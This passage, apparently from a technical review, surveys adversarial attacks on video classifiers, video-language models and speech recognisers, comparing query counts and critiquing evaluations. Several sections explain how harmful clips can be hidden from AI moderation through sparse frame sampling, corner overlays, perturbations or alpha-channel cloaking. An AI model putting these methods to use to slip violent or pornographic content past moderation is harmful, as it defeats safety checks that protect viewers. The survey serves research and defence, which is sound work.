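| I3D | HMDB-51 | 34,260 (96.8%) | 1,152 (100%) | 30 |
| I3D | Kinetics-400 | 54,528 (100%) | 1,012 (100%) | 54 |
| CNN+LSTM | UCF-101 | 84,294 (93.1%) | 784 (100%) | 108 |
| CNN+LSTM | HMDB-51 | 44,944 (98.0%) | 197 (100%) | 228 |
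| CNN+LSTM | Kinetics-400 | 70,897 (97.0%) | 293 (100%) | 242 |

Jiang and colleagues write that non-targeted attacks need about 10% as many queries as targeted ones, but by their own figures the share is between 0.4% and 6%.

The averages leave out failed attacks, so they understate how many queries the targeted attack used. On UCF-101, seven of the 101 targeted attacks on CNN+LSTM failed. Counting each failure as 300,000 queries raises the average from 84,294 to about 99,000 and the ratio from 108 to 127.

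The ratio is highest for CNN+LSTM mainly because the non-targeted attack on it took only 197 queries, enough for about four steps at 48 queries per estimate. CNN+LSTM was the less accurate model (76% on UCF-101, compared with 91% for I3D), and Jiang and colleagues suggest that lower accuracy makes a model easier to push off the right label but harder to steer toward a chosen one. They also point out that the image classifiers used as surrogates resemble part of the CNN+LSTM model. Its frame network is a ResNet trained on ImageNet, as is one of the three surrogates. Transfer may therefore explain much of the non-targeted result, and an attacker who knows nothing about a model can't count on having such a similar surrogate.

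### How much the image models and patches helped

Jiang and colleagues tested which parts of V-BAD mattered by changing one at a time and attacking videos from 20 UCF-101 categories. The query counts suggest these attacks were targeted. With all three image classifiers, every attack succeeded, using an average of 49,797 queries. With random signs, attacks took 107,499 queries and succeeded 95% of the time. When every sign was +1, successful attacks took 51,786 queries on average, but 30% of attacks failed. Assigning pixels to patches at random, instead of keeping neighbours together, raised the average to 77,881 queries.

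The researchers also ran NES on individual pixels, without patches or image models. On UCF-101 clips and I3D, that took 104,986 queries for a targeted attack and 11,571 for a non-targeted one. V-BAD is clearly better, but NES still succeeded in 98% of non-targeted attacks and 96% of targeted ones. These results are surprising because Jiang and colleagues expected video to require about a hundred times as many queries as images. The comparable attack on single images, with the same limit and only the top label and score visible, took a median of 49,624 queries. A 32-frame clip has 18 times as many values as one of those images, but the targeted NES attack needed only about twice as many queries.

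A rough calculation helps explain this. When the attacker takes a step, the score changes by about

(length of the step) · (length of the gradient) · (cosine similarity).

Cosine similarity measures how well the step's direction matches the gradient's, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular. With m random directions in a space of d numbers, NES achieves a cosine similarity of about √(m/d), which shrinks as the input grows. But the perturbation limit applies to each value separately, so a larger input gives the attacker more values to change. A step that moves every value by α has length α√d, and multiplying this length by the cosine similarity cancels the d. A larger input therefore does not make a step less effective, as long as the gradient has a similar length.

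The measured similarities fit this account. For NES on individual pixels, which used 48 directions, the formula gives 0.0032, and Jiang and colleagues measured 0.0030. V-BAD used 24 directions, which would give 0.0022 in a randomly chosen smaller space, but they measured 0.0047, about twice as much. Shrinking the search space therefore helps only if the smaller space contains more of the gradient than a random space of the same size would, as V-BAD's patches apparently did. V-BAD's estimate is still almost perpendicular to the true gradient, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

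### Changing only some frames and regions

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, tried to save queries by leaving parts of the video unchanged. They built on an image attack by Cheng and colleagues that searches for a direction in which to change the input. The attacker starts with the direction from the original video to one with another label, and finds how far along it the model's answer changes. The attacker then adjusts the direction in small steps to shorten this distance, until the changed video looks like the original.

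Wei and colleagues restrict the perturbation direction to certain frames and regions. To rank the frames, they restore one at a time and query the model. If the model still returns a wrong label with high confidence, that frame contributes little to the attack. They drop such frames as long as the average change per pixel stays below a threshold. In the remaining frames, they change only the parts that a standard algorithm identifies as standing out from the background.

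The tests used 16-frame clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51 and two models, C3D and LRCN. Compared with applying the image attack directly to video, the method cut the median number of queries by 27% to 32% for non-targeted attacks and by 8% to 29% for targeted ones. For C3D on UCF-101, the median was 12,940 queries for non-targeted attacks and 167,217 for targeted ones, about 13 times as many. The highest ratio of targeted to non-targeted queries was 47, for LRCN on the same dataset.

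In the targeted attack, the search for key frames used about 40% of the queries and did not save enough to make up for them. Selecting frames without selecting regions raised the median number of queries for C3D on UCF-101 from 207,945 to 313,229. Wei and colleagues suggest that the regions that matter for the video's true label may not matter much for the target label. Targeted attacks also produced larger perturbations. In the C3D example, the average change per pixel value was about 11 on a scale of 255, compared with 3 for the non-targeted attack.

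Every attack in this comparison succeeded, but the search begins with a video that already has a wrong label, so success is guaranteed unless the final perturbation is limited. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with V-BAD's, where an attack fails if any value differs by more than 0.05.

### Giving the noise a pattern over time

V-BAD treats video frames largely as separate pictures, while *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the movement between them. Compressed video files already contain motion vectors, which record where each block of pixels moved from. The attacker uses these to rearrange random noise so that pixels with the same movement get the same noise value. This noise replaces the independent random numbers in the gradient estimate.

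The attacker also keeps the gradient estimate from one step to the next and adjusts it, a technique taken from an earlier image attack called Bandits. Each round takes three queries, two to adjust the estimate and one to check whether the attack has succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues reran V-BAD on their own models for comparison. In non-targeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101, V-BAD needed an average of 8,819 queries and the motion-excited sampler needed 4,748. On TSN2D, a model that uses 2D image filters, the averages were 17,638 and 5,353. The 8,819 average is more than double the 3,642 that Jiang and colleagues reported, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted each failure as the maximum of 60,000 queries. Three failures among 101 videos add about 1,800 to the average. They also used a stricter limit of 0.03, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

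For targeted attacks, they set the limit at 0.05 and allowed up to 200,000 queries. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects, their method averaged fewer than 25,000 queries on each model, while V-BAD averaged 71,791 on I3D and 52,182 on TSN2D. On HMDB-51 with TSN2D, their method succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 65% for V-BAD.

The Bandits method accounts for some of the reduction in queries. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to video without motion information, it needed fewer queries than V-BAD in four of eight non-targeted comparisons. The motion pattern also reduced queries. In a smaller test on Kinetics-400 and I3D, the full method took 3,089 queries, compared with 11,416 when every frame had independent noise and 10,250 when random values replaced the real motion values.

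Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, found that the noise doesn't have to follow the objects in the video. Their method, GEO-TRAP, draws noise for one frame, then shifts and rescales it by random amounts for each of the others. Three numbers per frame describe these changes, so for a 32-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels, the search covers 150,528 noise values and 96 movement values instead of 4.8 million noise values. GEO-TRAP keeps the two-query update. In tests on four models and two datasets, it used on average over 45% fewer queries than the motion-excited sampler, for both targeted and non-targeted attacks.

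Together, the two papers suggest that a perturbation needs some coherent pattern from frame to frame, but that the original video's motion isn't necessarily the best one. How many queries such a pattern saves depends on the data. The savings were largest on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures that differ mainly in their movement, where non-targeted attacks on the SlowFast model took 521 queries instead of 1,906. On UCF-101, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action, the saving for the TPN model was only 13% for non-targeted attacks and 6% for targeted ones.

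Li and colleagues allowed changes of 10 out of 255 and tested both goals on the same models. Their results for UCF-101 were:

| Model | Non-targeted: average queries (success rate) | Targeted: average queries (success rate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 11,490 (86.2%) | 71,820 (85.8%) | 6 |
| SlowFast | 1,547 (98.8%) | 21,878 (95.0%) | 14 |
| TPN | 17,716 (76.1%) | 141,629 (40.0%) | 8 |
| I3D | 4,887 (97.4%) | 76,708 (74.6%) | 16 |

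These ratios are much lower than V-BAD's, partly because the averages count each failed attack at the maximum number of queries, which was 60,000 for non-targeted attacks and 200,000 for targeted ones. If every attack failed, the ratio would be 3.3 whatever the true difficulty. For TPN, 60% of targeted attacks failed, and these failures account for about 120,000 of the average of 141,629 queries. TPN's success rates give a better idea of the difference, since 76% of non-targeted attacks succeeded but only 40% of targeted ones did.

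### The cheapest attacks so far

Later methods have brought non-targeted attacks down to a few hundred queries on some models. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which trains two software agents by trial and error. One picks the frames to change. The other picks a large region in each frame and then a smaller patch within it. Both receive a reward when the model's confidence in the true label falls. Once the model misclassifies the video, the attack removes any unnecessary changes.

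On UCF-101, the best version of the new method needed an average of 306 queries on the TSM model and 373 on TSN, with success rates of 94% and 96%. In the same comparison, V-BAD needed 2,803 and 2,450 queries and succeeded 84% of the time on both. AstFocus, an earlier attack that also uses learning agents, needed 1,138 and 2,015 queries but had slightly higher success rates. The new method's results vary a lot with the type of distortion. On C3D with HMDB-51, one type took 320 queries and another took 8,710.

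An attacker would also need queries to train the agents, which learn from the attacked model's answers. Ramesh Babu and colleagues set aside 70% of the videos for training, or about 9,300 for UCF-101. Even at ten queries per video, training would take more than 90,000 queries, so the low query counts matter most to someone who wants to attack many videos on the same model. All the attacks in the comparison are non-targeted.

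*TenAd* (2025) shrinks the search differently. It treats a video as a four-dimensional block of numbers (frame, height, width and colour) and looks only for perturbations with a simple, "low-rank" structure. The simplest kind is the product of four short lists, one for each dimension. For a 32-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels, they would hold 32 + 224 + 224 + 3 = 483 numbers. *TenAd* reports higher success rates and fewer queries than earlier methods on standard datasets. As with V-BAD's patches, the reduction in queries depends on how much of the gradient such a small space can capture.

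### Attacks on video search

Some systems return a list of similar videos instead of a label. A targeted attacker tries to alter a video so that it produces the same list as a chosen target video. *DUO* (Yao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) attacks such systems in two stages. It first trains a surrogate model on the system's answers, teaching it to place higher-ranked videos closer to the query, and uses the surrogate to choose a few frames and pixels and compute an initial perturbation. It then queries the real system with small changes to those pixels, keeping each change that brings the list closer to the target's.

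DUO's perturbations are very sparse. In one test on UCF-101 with I3D, it changed about 2,800 of a clip's 602,112 values, spread over four of its 16 frames. A surrogate trained on 165 videos worked about as well as one trained on 3,616.

The evidence that DUO reaches its targets is weaker. Yao and colleagues count an attack as successful if it makes the list even slightly more similar to the target's. In the I3D test, the similarity score was already 48.7% with no attack, which is surprisingly high for randomly chosen pairs of videos. DUO raised it to 56.4%. A simpler attack that changed random pixels raised it to 52.8%, and one that relied entirely on transfer raised it to 49.0%, which also counted as a success. Across all the systems and both datasets, DUO's best results improved the score by 8 to 24 percentage points. Each figure is an average over only ten pairs of videos.

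A targeted success means more against a video classifier than against a retrieval system, because a classifier either returns the target label or doesn't. One of the examples Yao and colleagues use to motivate their work doesn't need a targeted attack. To get a plagiarised video past a copy detector, the uploader only has to keep the original out of the results, so any list of unrelated videos is enough.

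### What would be different on a live service

Yao and colleagues describe video search as a cloud-based service, but like the other researchers, they built the systems they attacked. Working locally makes these attacks easier. The attacker can give the model exact pixel values, while a cloud service usually receives a compressed video file. The model also processes every frame of a prepared clip, while a service may skip most of them.

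V-BAD depends on precise pixel values. An ordinary video file stores brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the patches are 28 by 28 pixels, a typical query in V-BAD's targeted attack changes each value by about 0.00000002. Rounding to the nearest level would erase nearly all of that change, even before compression, and the service would return almost the same score every time. An attacker could use larger changes, but Jiang and colleagues chose tiny ones because larger ones risk losing the target label. The motion-excited sampler changes values by about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels, which would survive rounding but perhaps not compression.

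Price is less of an obstacle. If Google charged every clip as one minute of video, V-BAD's average query counts for I3D on UCF-101 would cost about $6,000 for a targeted attack and $260 for a non-targeted one. That is a lot for a single clip of just over a second, but a determined attacker could afford it. The provider might notice tens of thousands of nearly identical clips, although Yao and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

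## Video-language models

The classifiers in V-BAD's tests return one label from a fixed list. A video-language model answers questions about a video in ordinary text, so it can summarise footage or check an upload against a policy. It passes the video through several stages that discard information, and an attacker can exploit those losses without querying the model. Other zero-query attacks compute a faint perturbation on a public model, add it to the video, and rely on it transferring to the target model.

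### From video to answer

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that most open video-language models share:

1. Frame sampling. The system picks a small number of frames, usually at even intervals.
2. Visual encoding. A network trained on pictures and captions divides each frame into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes its content.
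3. Token compression. The system merges neighbouring tokens so that all the frames fit into the language model's input.
4. Fusion. A small network called a projector converts the remaining tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

Compression is necessary because language models have a maximum input length. If N frames produce P tokens each and the question takes up L tokens, the total has to satisfy

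N · P + L ≤ B

where B is the maximum. A grid of 14 by 14 patches gives 196 tokens per frame, so 64 frames would take 12,544 tokens. That is too many for a model with B = 8,192, the limit that Cao and colleagues use as an example. Averaging each block of two by two tokens leaves 49 per frame, or 3,136 in total.

Sampling rules vary among the 17 open models in their survey. VideoLLaMA 2 takes 8 or 16 frames from a video of any length and LLaVA-OneVision takes 32, while VideoLLaMA 3 takes one frame per second. When the number of frames is fixed, the gaps between sampled frames grow with the video's length. In an hour-long video, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost two minutes apart.

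### What sixteen frames can miss

A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. If a model samples 16 of them at even intervals, including the first and the last, the samples are 8 seconds apart. A four-second event can fall entirely between two samples, so the model receives none of its frames, although a person watching the video would see it clearly.

An event placed at random can start at any point in the first 116 seconds. It fits inside a gap between sampled frames if it starts in the first four seconds of that gap, which gives 15 · 4 = 60 seconds of such starting times. The model therefore has a 60 / 116, or about 52%, chance of missing the event entirely. Otherwise, exactly one of the 16 frames shows it. With eight frames, the chance of a complete miss rises to 79%. Picking 16 frames at random, the defence that Hosseini and colleagues proposed for Google's service, covers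 no more of the video and gives about a 58% chance of a complete miss.

### Visible content that models fail to report

Cao and colleagues tested how often models overlook harmful content that a person would notice. They took 200 ordinary videos from a public dataset and paired each with a clip of violence, crime or pornography, using ten clips per category. They added the clips in three ways: in place of a four-second segment, as a small picture in the corner of every frame, or as a transparent layer over every frame. The attacker does not need to access or query the model.

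The researchers then asked five open models one yes/no question per video, such as "Does this video contain violence?" The omission rate is the share of altered videos for which the model answered no. An attacker who wants a "no" has chosen the answer in advance, but any oversight by the model will do, so the goal fits neither the targeted nor the non-targeted definition neatly. The average omission rates for the five models were:

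| How the clip was added | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced segment | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Corner picture | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent layer | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sparse sampling, the first of the three causes that Cao and colleagues propose, applies only to the replaced segment, and it cannot fully explain the results even there. By the calculation above, a model that reported everything in its 16 sampled frames would miss about half of the four-second clips in a two-minute video, but the models missed more than nine in ten. They must often have received a frame from the clip and still answered no. ShareGPT4Video, one of the five models, picks its frames by content instead of at even intervals, and it missed at least 95% of the replaced segments in every category.

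The second cause is that token compression loses spatial detail. Suppose a feature has a strength of 8 in one patch and 0 in the three patches around it. Averaging the four patches gives a single token with a strength of 2. The features of an object that fills the frame stay strong because neighbouring patches contain similar features, but those of a small picture in a corner become much weaker. The omission rate for corner pictures varied widely between models. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B omitted 41% of the pornographic ones, while VideoLLaMA 2 and ShareGPT4Video omitted all of them. Cao and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models did better because they preserve more spatial detail.

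The third cause is that the language model makes weak use of visual evidence. With the transparent layer, the harmful clip covers the whole of every sampled frame, so neither sampling nor the clip's small size can explain the failure. To locate the failure, the researchers compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its own visual encoder, SigLIP, on 100 ordinary and 100 altered videos per category. Both recognised the ordinary videos well, but the full model did much worse than the encoder on the altered ones. The evidence was therefore present at the encoder but had less effect on the final answer. However, token compression also comes after the encoder, so this comparison cannot separate the second cause from the third.

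The study would be stronger if it gave each model's omission rate for the harmful clips shown on their own. ShareGPT4Video answered no for at least 90% of the videos in all nine combinations of method and category, but a model that answered no to almost everything would produce the same pattern. The results for LLaVA-Video-7B include something close to a control, because that model usually recognised the harmful clip once it covered most of the frame, though less consistently for crime. At least for that model, the way the clip was added affected whether it was recognised.

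A yes answer did not always show that the model had noticed the clip, either. When Cao and colleagues asked for the time, place and nature of the harmful event, the model gave the wrong time range in all nine published examples. It placed one theft 59 minutes into a video less than two minutes long. Some answers described harmless scenes from the original video. The direct question probably also made the task easier than summarising, since it specified what to look for.

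### Why cleaning the frames does not help

Many defences against adversarial examples are meant to remove the attacker's perturbation before the input reaches the model, for example by blurring the input, compressing it or rebuilding it with an image generator. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of these defences on videos with harmful clips added. Three of the researchers also worked on the omission study, so this follow-up is not independent confirmation.

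They distinguish two ways harmful content can go unreported. In omission, the harmful frames never enter the sample. This group includes replaced segments and two versions of PoisonVID, an attack on models that choose frames by their relevance to the user's question. PoisonVID lowers the relevance scores of the harmful frames. In suppression, the model receives the harmful frames but loses the evidence in a later stage. This group includes corner pictures and transparent layers.

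If V_S is the set of sampled frames, d the cleaning step and q the question, the model's answer is

y = f(d(V_S), q)

The cleaning step d works only on the sampled frames V_S, so it cannot restore a frame that was not sampled. With suppression, the evidence is still in the frames during cleaning, but the cleaning step does not control the compression and fusion that follow.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 825 combinations of five open models, eleven defences, five attacks and three categories of content, with 100 videos in each. They used only videos that had already fooled the undefended model, so the detection rate without a defence was zero. With a defence, detection averaged 4.9% for the omission attacks and 3.0% for the suppression attacks. A few combinations did much better. In one, the 32-billion-parameter LLaVA model, with a defence designed to remove adversarial patches, detected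 pornography in 41% of videos under a version of PoisonVID.

The omission attacks often left behind some of the evidence they were meant to remove, which may explain why they were easier to defend against. Zhu and colleagues note that the harmful clip typically took up about one of the 32 sampled frames, so many of these videos did not meet the strict definition of omission.

The near-zero rates are not very surprising, because the defences remove perturbations and the added clips contain none. The researchers also measured how closely SigLIP's description of the frames matched the harmful category before and after cleaning. Cleaning hardly ever improved the match, and some defences weakened it. VideoPure, a video defence, reduced it by 21% for omission and 29% for suppression. VideoPure uses the motion between neighbouring frames to decide what to remove, but the sampled frames can be seconds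 apart, so it has no continuous motion to follow.

The choice of model accounted for 25.4% of the variation in detection rates, and the choice of defence for 3.1%. Averaged over everything else, the detection rate was 8.2% for the 32-billion-parameter LLaVA model and 7.9% for VideoLLaMA 3, but 0.1% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. More than half of the variation did not come from the model, defence, attack or category alone, so a defence could still be useful for a particular model and type of content.

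In the most informative test, Zhu and colleagues removed token compression for corner pictures and transparent layers, with two of the better defences in place. The average detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11.0%, and VideoLLaMA 3's rate for pornography rose by 28 percentage points. This is direct evidence for the second cause in the omission study, which the comparison with SigLIP could not provide. Even without compression, the models still missed 89% of the videos, so most of the failures must have another explanation. ShareGPT4Video and LLaVA-Video-7B gained little, and the researchers suggest that these models' visual features contained too little usable evidence. All the videos in this test contained harmful content, so it is unclear whether the extra tokens also caused more false alarms.

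### Perturbations computed on other models

When a perturbation transfers from a surrogate model, the attacker doesn't need to query the target model to create it. Frame sampling makes transfer harder for video-language models, because the attacker doesn't know which frames the model will use.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, address this with a non-targeted attack called I2V-MLLM. The surrogate is BLIP-2, a public model that answers questions about single images. The attack works in three steps:

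1. Divide the video into short clips and take the first frame of each.
2. Compute a perturbation for these frames that makes BLIP-2's visual features as different as possible from those of the original frames. The attack does this both at the visual encoder and after the projector, where it also pushes the features away from a correct caption.
3. Copy each perturbation to the rest of its clip, so that any frame the attacked model samples is perturbed.

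The third step raised the average success rate on four open models from 32.7% to 58.0%. That is close to the 60.5% average of a white-box attack that the researchers ran on the same models for comparison. The perturbation limit was 16 on a scale of 255, and halving it to 8 reduced the average success rate to 40.7%.

Huang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of correctly answered questions that the model got wrong after the attack. This can make a weak attack look better than it is, because some correct answers turn wrong while some wrong ones turn right. An earlier attack had a success rate of 8.7% on Chat-UniVi, even though the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 60.9% to 61.5%. Accuracy is therefore a useful check, and I2V-MLLM reduced it a great deal:

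| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 34.7% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 26.1% | 63.1% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 17.1% | 74.9% |

These results are for MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos. On a second set, MSRVTT-QA, the average success rate was 60.8% in the detailed results but 58.3% in the abstract. The captions in the second step came from the test questions and their correct answers, which helped the attack. A real attacker would not know what users will ask. In a smaller test, using the questions without the answers lowered the average by only one percentage point, but this still required knowing the questions.

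Many video systems use the same few public encoders, which gives attackers another way to target them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, attack systems built on video foundation models, large networks trained on general video that developers adapt to their own tasks. Their method, TVA, is also non-targeted and sends no queries. It changes the video so that the public encoder's features move away from the original ones and no longer change smoothly from frame to frame. The attacker doesn't need to know what task the finished system performs.

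One test used VideoMAE, a public encoder, to attack four systems that find and label actions in long videos, with perturbations limited to 8 out of 255. Three of the systems used VideoMAE unchanged, and their scores on a standard accuracy measure fell from about 50% to below 1%. The fourth, AdaTAD, used a version retrained for its task, and its score fell from 53.2% to 4.1%. The attacker had full access to a central part of the first three systems, so the attacks on them were gray-box by the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, even if the rest of each system was unknown.

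Lu and colleagues attacked open video-language models through their encoders. For VideoLLaVA, they computed perturbations on its encoder, LanguageBind, and the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time on average over 20 kinds of question. A basic gradient attack on the same encoder succeeded 29.5% of the time. On LLaVA-NeXT, with SigLIP as the surrogate, TVA averaged 61.4% over three kinds of question, only about two points more than a standard method. Access to the right encoder seems to have mattered more for LLaVA-NeXT than the details of TVA.

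*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses no step-by-step optimisation. The attacker picks the frame with the most motion from a second video and uses a public classifier to map the details that most influenced the classifier's label for that frame. The attacker then scales this map down and adds the same faint pattern to every frame of the video under attack, so it doesn't matter which frames the model samples.

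The main tests were non-targeted attacks on two video classifiers, C3D and I3D, using 100 correctly classified videos from each of three datasets. Success rates ranged from 70% to 74%. On C3D, an earlier attack that took about 4,000 queries per video succeeded at a similar rate, 72%. FeatureFool's changes to the videos are fairly small, with a PSNR of 28 to 30 decibels, compared with about 19 at best for the noisy frames in the 2017 attack on Google. However, Tang and colleagues let the attacker compute the pattern on public versions of C3D and I3D, the same two kinds of network that they attack, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar classifier.

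They also applied the pattern to 60 clips of violence, crime and pornography and report that two open video-language models, VideoLLaMA 2 and ShareGPT4Video, failed to recognise more than 70% of them. Both models had already overlooked most of the harmful content in the omission study, which used no perturbation. The effect of FeatureFool is the difference between its failure rate and the rate for the unaltered clips, so this effect could be much smaller than 70 percentage points.

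### When the viewer and the model receive different pictures

Some video formats store a fourth value for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This is the alpha value, which sets how opaque the pixel is. A video player blends the pixel with its own background before showing it:

displayed colour = α · stored colour + (1 − α) · background colour

Most recognition models accept only the three colour values, so the software that prepares their input discards alpha. Suppose a grey pixel has a stored brightness of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.25. On a player with a black background, the viewer sees a brightness of 0.2, while the model receives 0.8. If this happens across a whole frame, the viewer and the model can receive entirely different scenes.

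*Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this mismatch in α-Cloak, an attack that combines two videos in one file so that people see an ordinary video while the model receives one the attacker chose. The attack needs no queries or surrogate model, and it is targeted because the attacker decides which scene the model will describe. The researchers tested five object detectors, which are programs that locate and name the objects in a frame, and an open vision-language model called Open-VCLIP. For the detectors, they checked whether the objects found in the combined video matched those in the hidden one, and report a success rate of 100%.

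A perfect score is less remarkable here than it would be for a perturbation. As with the car frames inserted into Google's sample videos, the network correctly identifies the input it receives. Once the software has discarded alpha, only the hidden video is left, and almost any working model will describe it. Success depends on conditions outside the model. The system has to accept a format with transparency, which excludes ordinary MP4 files, and people have to watch the video in a player with a suitable background. On a white background, the hidden scene could become visible. If the system first converts the file to a format without alpha and shows people that copy, they will see the same hidden video as the model.

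### Commercial models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that the researchers ran themselves, though two of the studies also report tests on commercial models. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on SigLIP and tested them on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with success rates of 48.8% and 33.3%. The test covered only action recognition, with a perturbation limit of 16 out of 255, twice the limit in the study's other tests.

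These two figures matter because the companies do not publish their models' encoders, so the attacker could not know which surrogate to pick. But Lu and colleagues report them in one sentence, without giving the number of videos or a comparison with random noise of the same strength. Since even a nearly harmless attack on Chat-UniVi had a success rate of 8.7%, some of the changed answers may have had little to do with the perturbation. The result is reasonable evidence that the attack transfers to commercial models, but a poor guide to how often it does. Both models are more than a year old.

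Yi and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for α-Cloak on Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the software around Gemini discards the alpha channel, the outcome should be the same every time, so even a small test would be informative. However, the result would apply only to that software, which Google can change without retraining the model.

Cao and colleagues did not test any commercial models and leave them to future work. Their omission rates may not carry over, partly because the rates depend heavily on the sampling rule. A commercial model that took one frame per second would receive about four frames of a four-second event, however long the video was, so sampling alone could not make it miss the event. It could still lose a small picture in a corner if it compressed its tokens heavily, or leave out of its output something its encoder had detected.

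## Speech and speaker recognition services

Speech recognition services turn a recording into text, while speaker recognition services identify whose voice it contains. Short recordings are cheap to submit, and researchers have tested attacks on commercial speech services much more thoroughly than on commercial video-language models.

### The two goals in sound

In speech recognition, the target is a phrase such as "unlock the door", and any wrong transcript meets the non-targeted goal. But speech recognisers also make mistakes on ordinary recordings, so researchers often judge non-targeted attacks by the word error rate (WER):

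WER = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words in the correct transcript

If a service transcribes "turn on the kitchen light" as "turn off the chicken light", two of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 40%. WER counts both errors equally, even though only the first reverses the command.

In speaker recognition, a targeted attacker wants to pass as one particular person, and a non-targeted attacker wants the system to return any wrong identity.

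The usual measure of how much an attack changes a recording is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original sound with the power of whatever the attacker added:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 decibels, the original has 100 times the power of the noise and, since power grows with the square of amplitude, 10 times its amplitude. A higher SNR means a smaller change, but not necessarily a less audible one, because the same noise is easier to hear in a pause than under a loud passage of music.

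### Why a chosen phrase is hard

The main difficulty in attacking a speech recogniser is the number of possible outputs, not the size of the input. The image classifiers in the early attacks had 1,000 possible labels. A speech recogniser can produce phrases of any length, and a list of 1,000 words is enough to form 999,000 phrases of two different words. A five-second recording at 16,000 values a second has 80,000 values, fewer than a single image in those early attacks.

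DeepSpeech is an open speech recogniser that Baidu designed and Mozilla implemented. Fifty times a second, it assigns a probability to each letter, the space between words and a blank symbol, written here as #. The simplest decoding method picks the most likely symbol each time, merges repeats and then removes the blanks, so "aab##b" becomes "abb". A five-second recording requires 250 choices. An attacker who wants a different phrase transcribed has to change enough of them to produce that phrase and suppress every word of the original.

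Many sequences of symbols produce the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum over all of them. Suppose a recording lasts three moments and the target is "hi". The model gives these probabilities:

| Moment | h | i | # |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Five sequences produce "hi", where "#" is the blank: "hhi" (probability 0.048), "hii" (0.032), "#hi" (0.060), "h#i" (0.080) and "hi#" (0.040). The total probability of "hi" is therefore 0.26. The transcript is empty because the blank is the most likely symbol at every position. If the attacker's noise raises the probability of "h" in the first position to 0.44 and lowers that of the blank to 0.46, the probability of "hi" rises to about 0.275. The transcript is still empty, so only an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that the noise helped.

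The perturbation also has to survive compression, which discards details that people are unlikely to hear, the same details in which an attacker would like to hide it. The attack is even harder when the recording is played over the air, because the loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the room adds noise and echoes. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds late. At 16,000 values a second, this adds a copy of the recording shifted by about 160 values, and every wall adds more copies. Any of these effects can prevent the service from transcribing the attacker's chosen phrase. They are less of a problem for a non-targeted attacker, because distorted speech is harder to transcribe anyway.

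### Searching with the probability of every letter

Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked a local copy of DeepSpeech. Their method begins with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate recordings by selection and random change:

1. The attacker makes many copies of the original recording and scores each by the probability that DeepSpeech gives the target phrase.
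2. The best candidates become parents. Each new candidate takes about half of its values from one parent and half from another.
3. The attacker adds random noise to some of the values, filtered so that it lies above 7 kilohertz, where human hearing is less sensitive. When the scores stop improving, the algorithm changes more values at a time.
4. Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the attacker switches to gradient estimation, nudging 100 random values one at a time instead of all 80,000 in a five-second recording.

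The researchers took 100 recordings from a public dataset and gave each a random two-word target. After up to 3,000 rounds of the attack, DeepSpeech transcribed 35% of the recordings exactly as their targets. An earlier white-box attack on the same model and dataset had succeeded every time, and a black-box attack on a simpler model that recognised single words had succeeded 87% of the time.

Most of the failures came close to the target, and the average across all recordings was 2.3 wrong characters. Taori and colleagues also report 89% similarity between transcript and target, but they divide the number of errors by the length of the original sentence instead of the target. In a two-word target of ten letters, 2.3 errors would be almost a quarter of the letters.

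The altered recordings had a 94.6% correlation with the originals. If the noise was unrelated to the speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 9 decibels, with the noise at roughly an eighth of the signal's power. The noise is less noticeable than this ratio would imply because it is high-pitched, but that also makes it easier to remove. A service that resampled the recording to 12,000 values a second would remove everything above 6 kilohertz, including most of the perturbation.

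The attack in this form would not work on a commercial service, because it needs the probability of every letter at every moment. The researchers also switched DeepSpeech to the simple method of choosing symbols described above. DeepSpeech normally keeps track of 500 candidate transcripts, which makes it harder to mislead. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right.

### A surrogate that learns from the service

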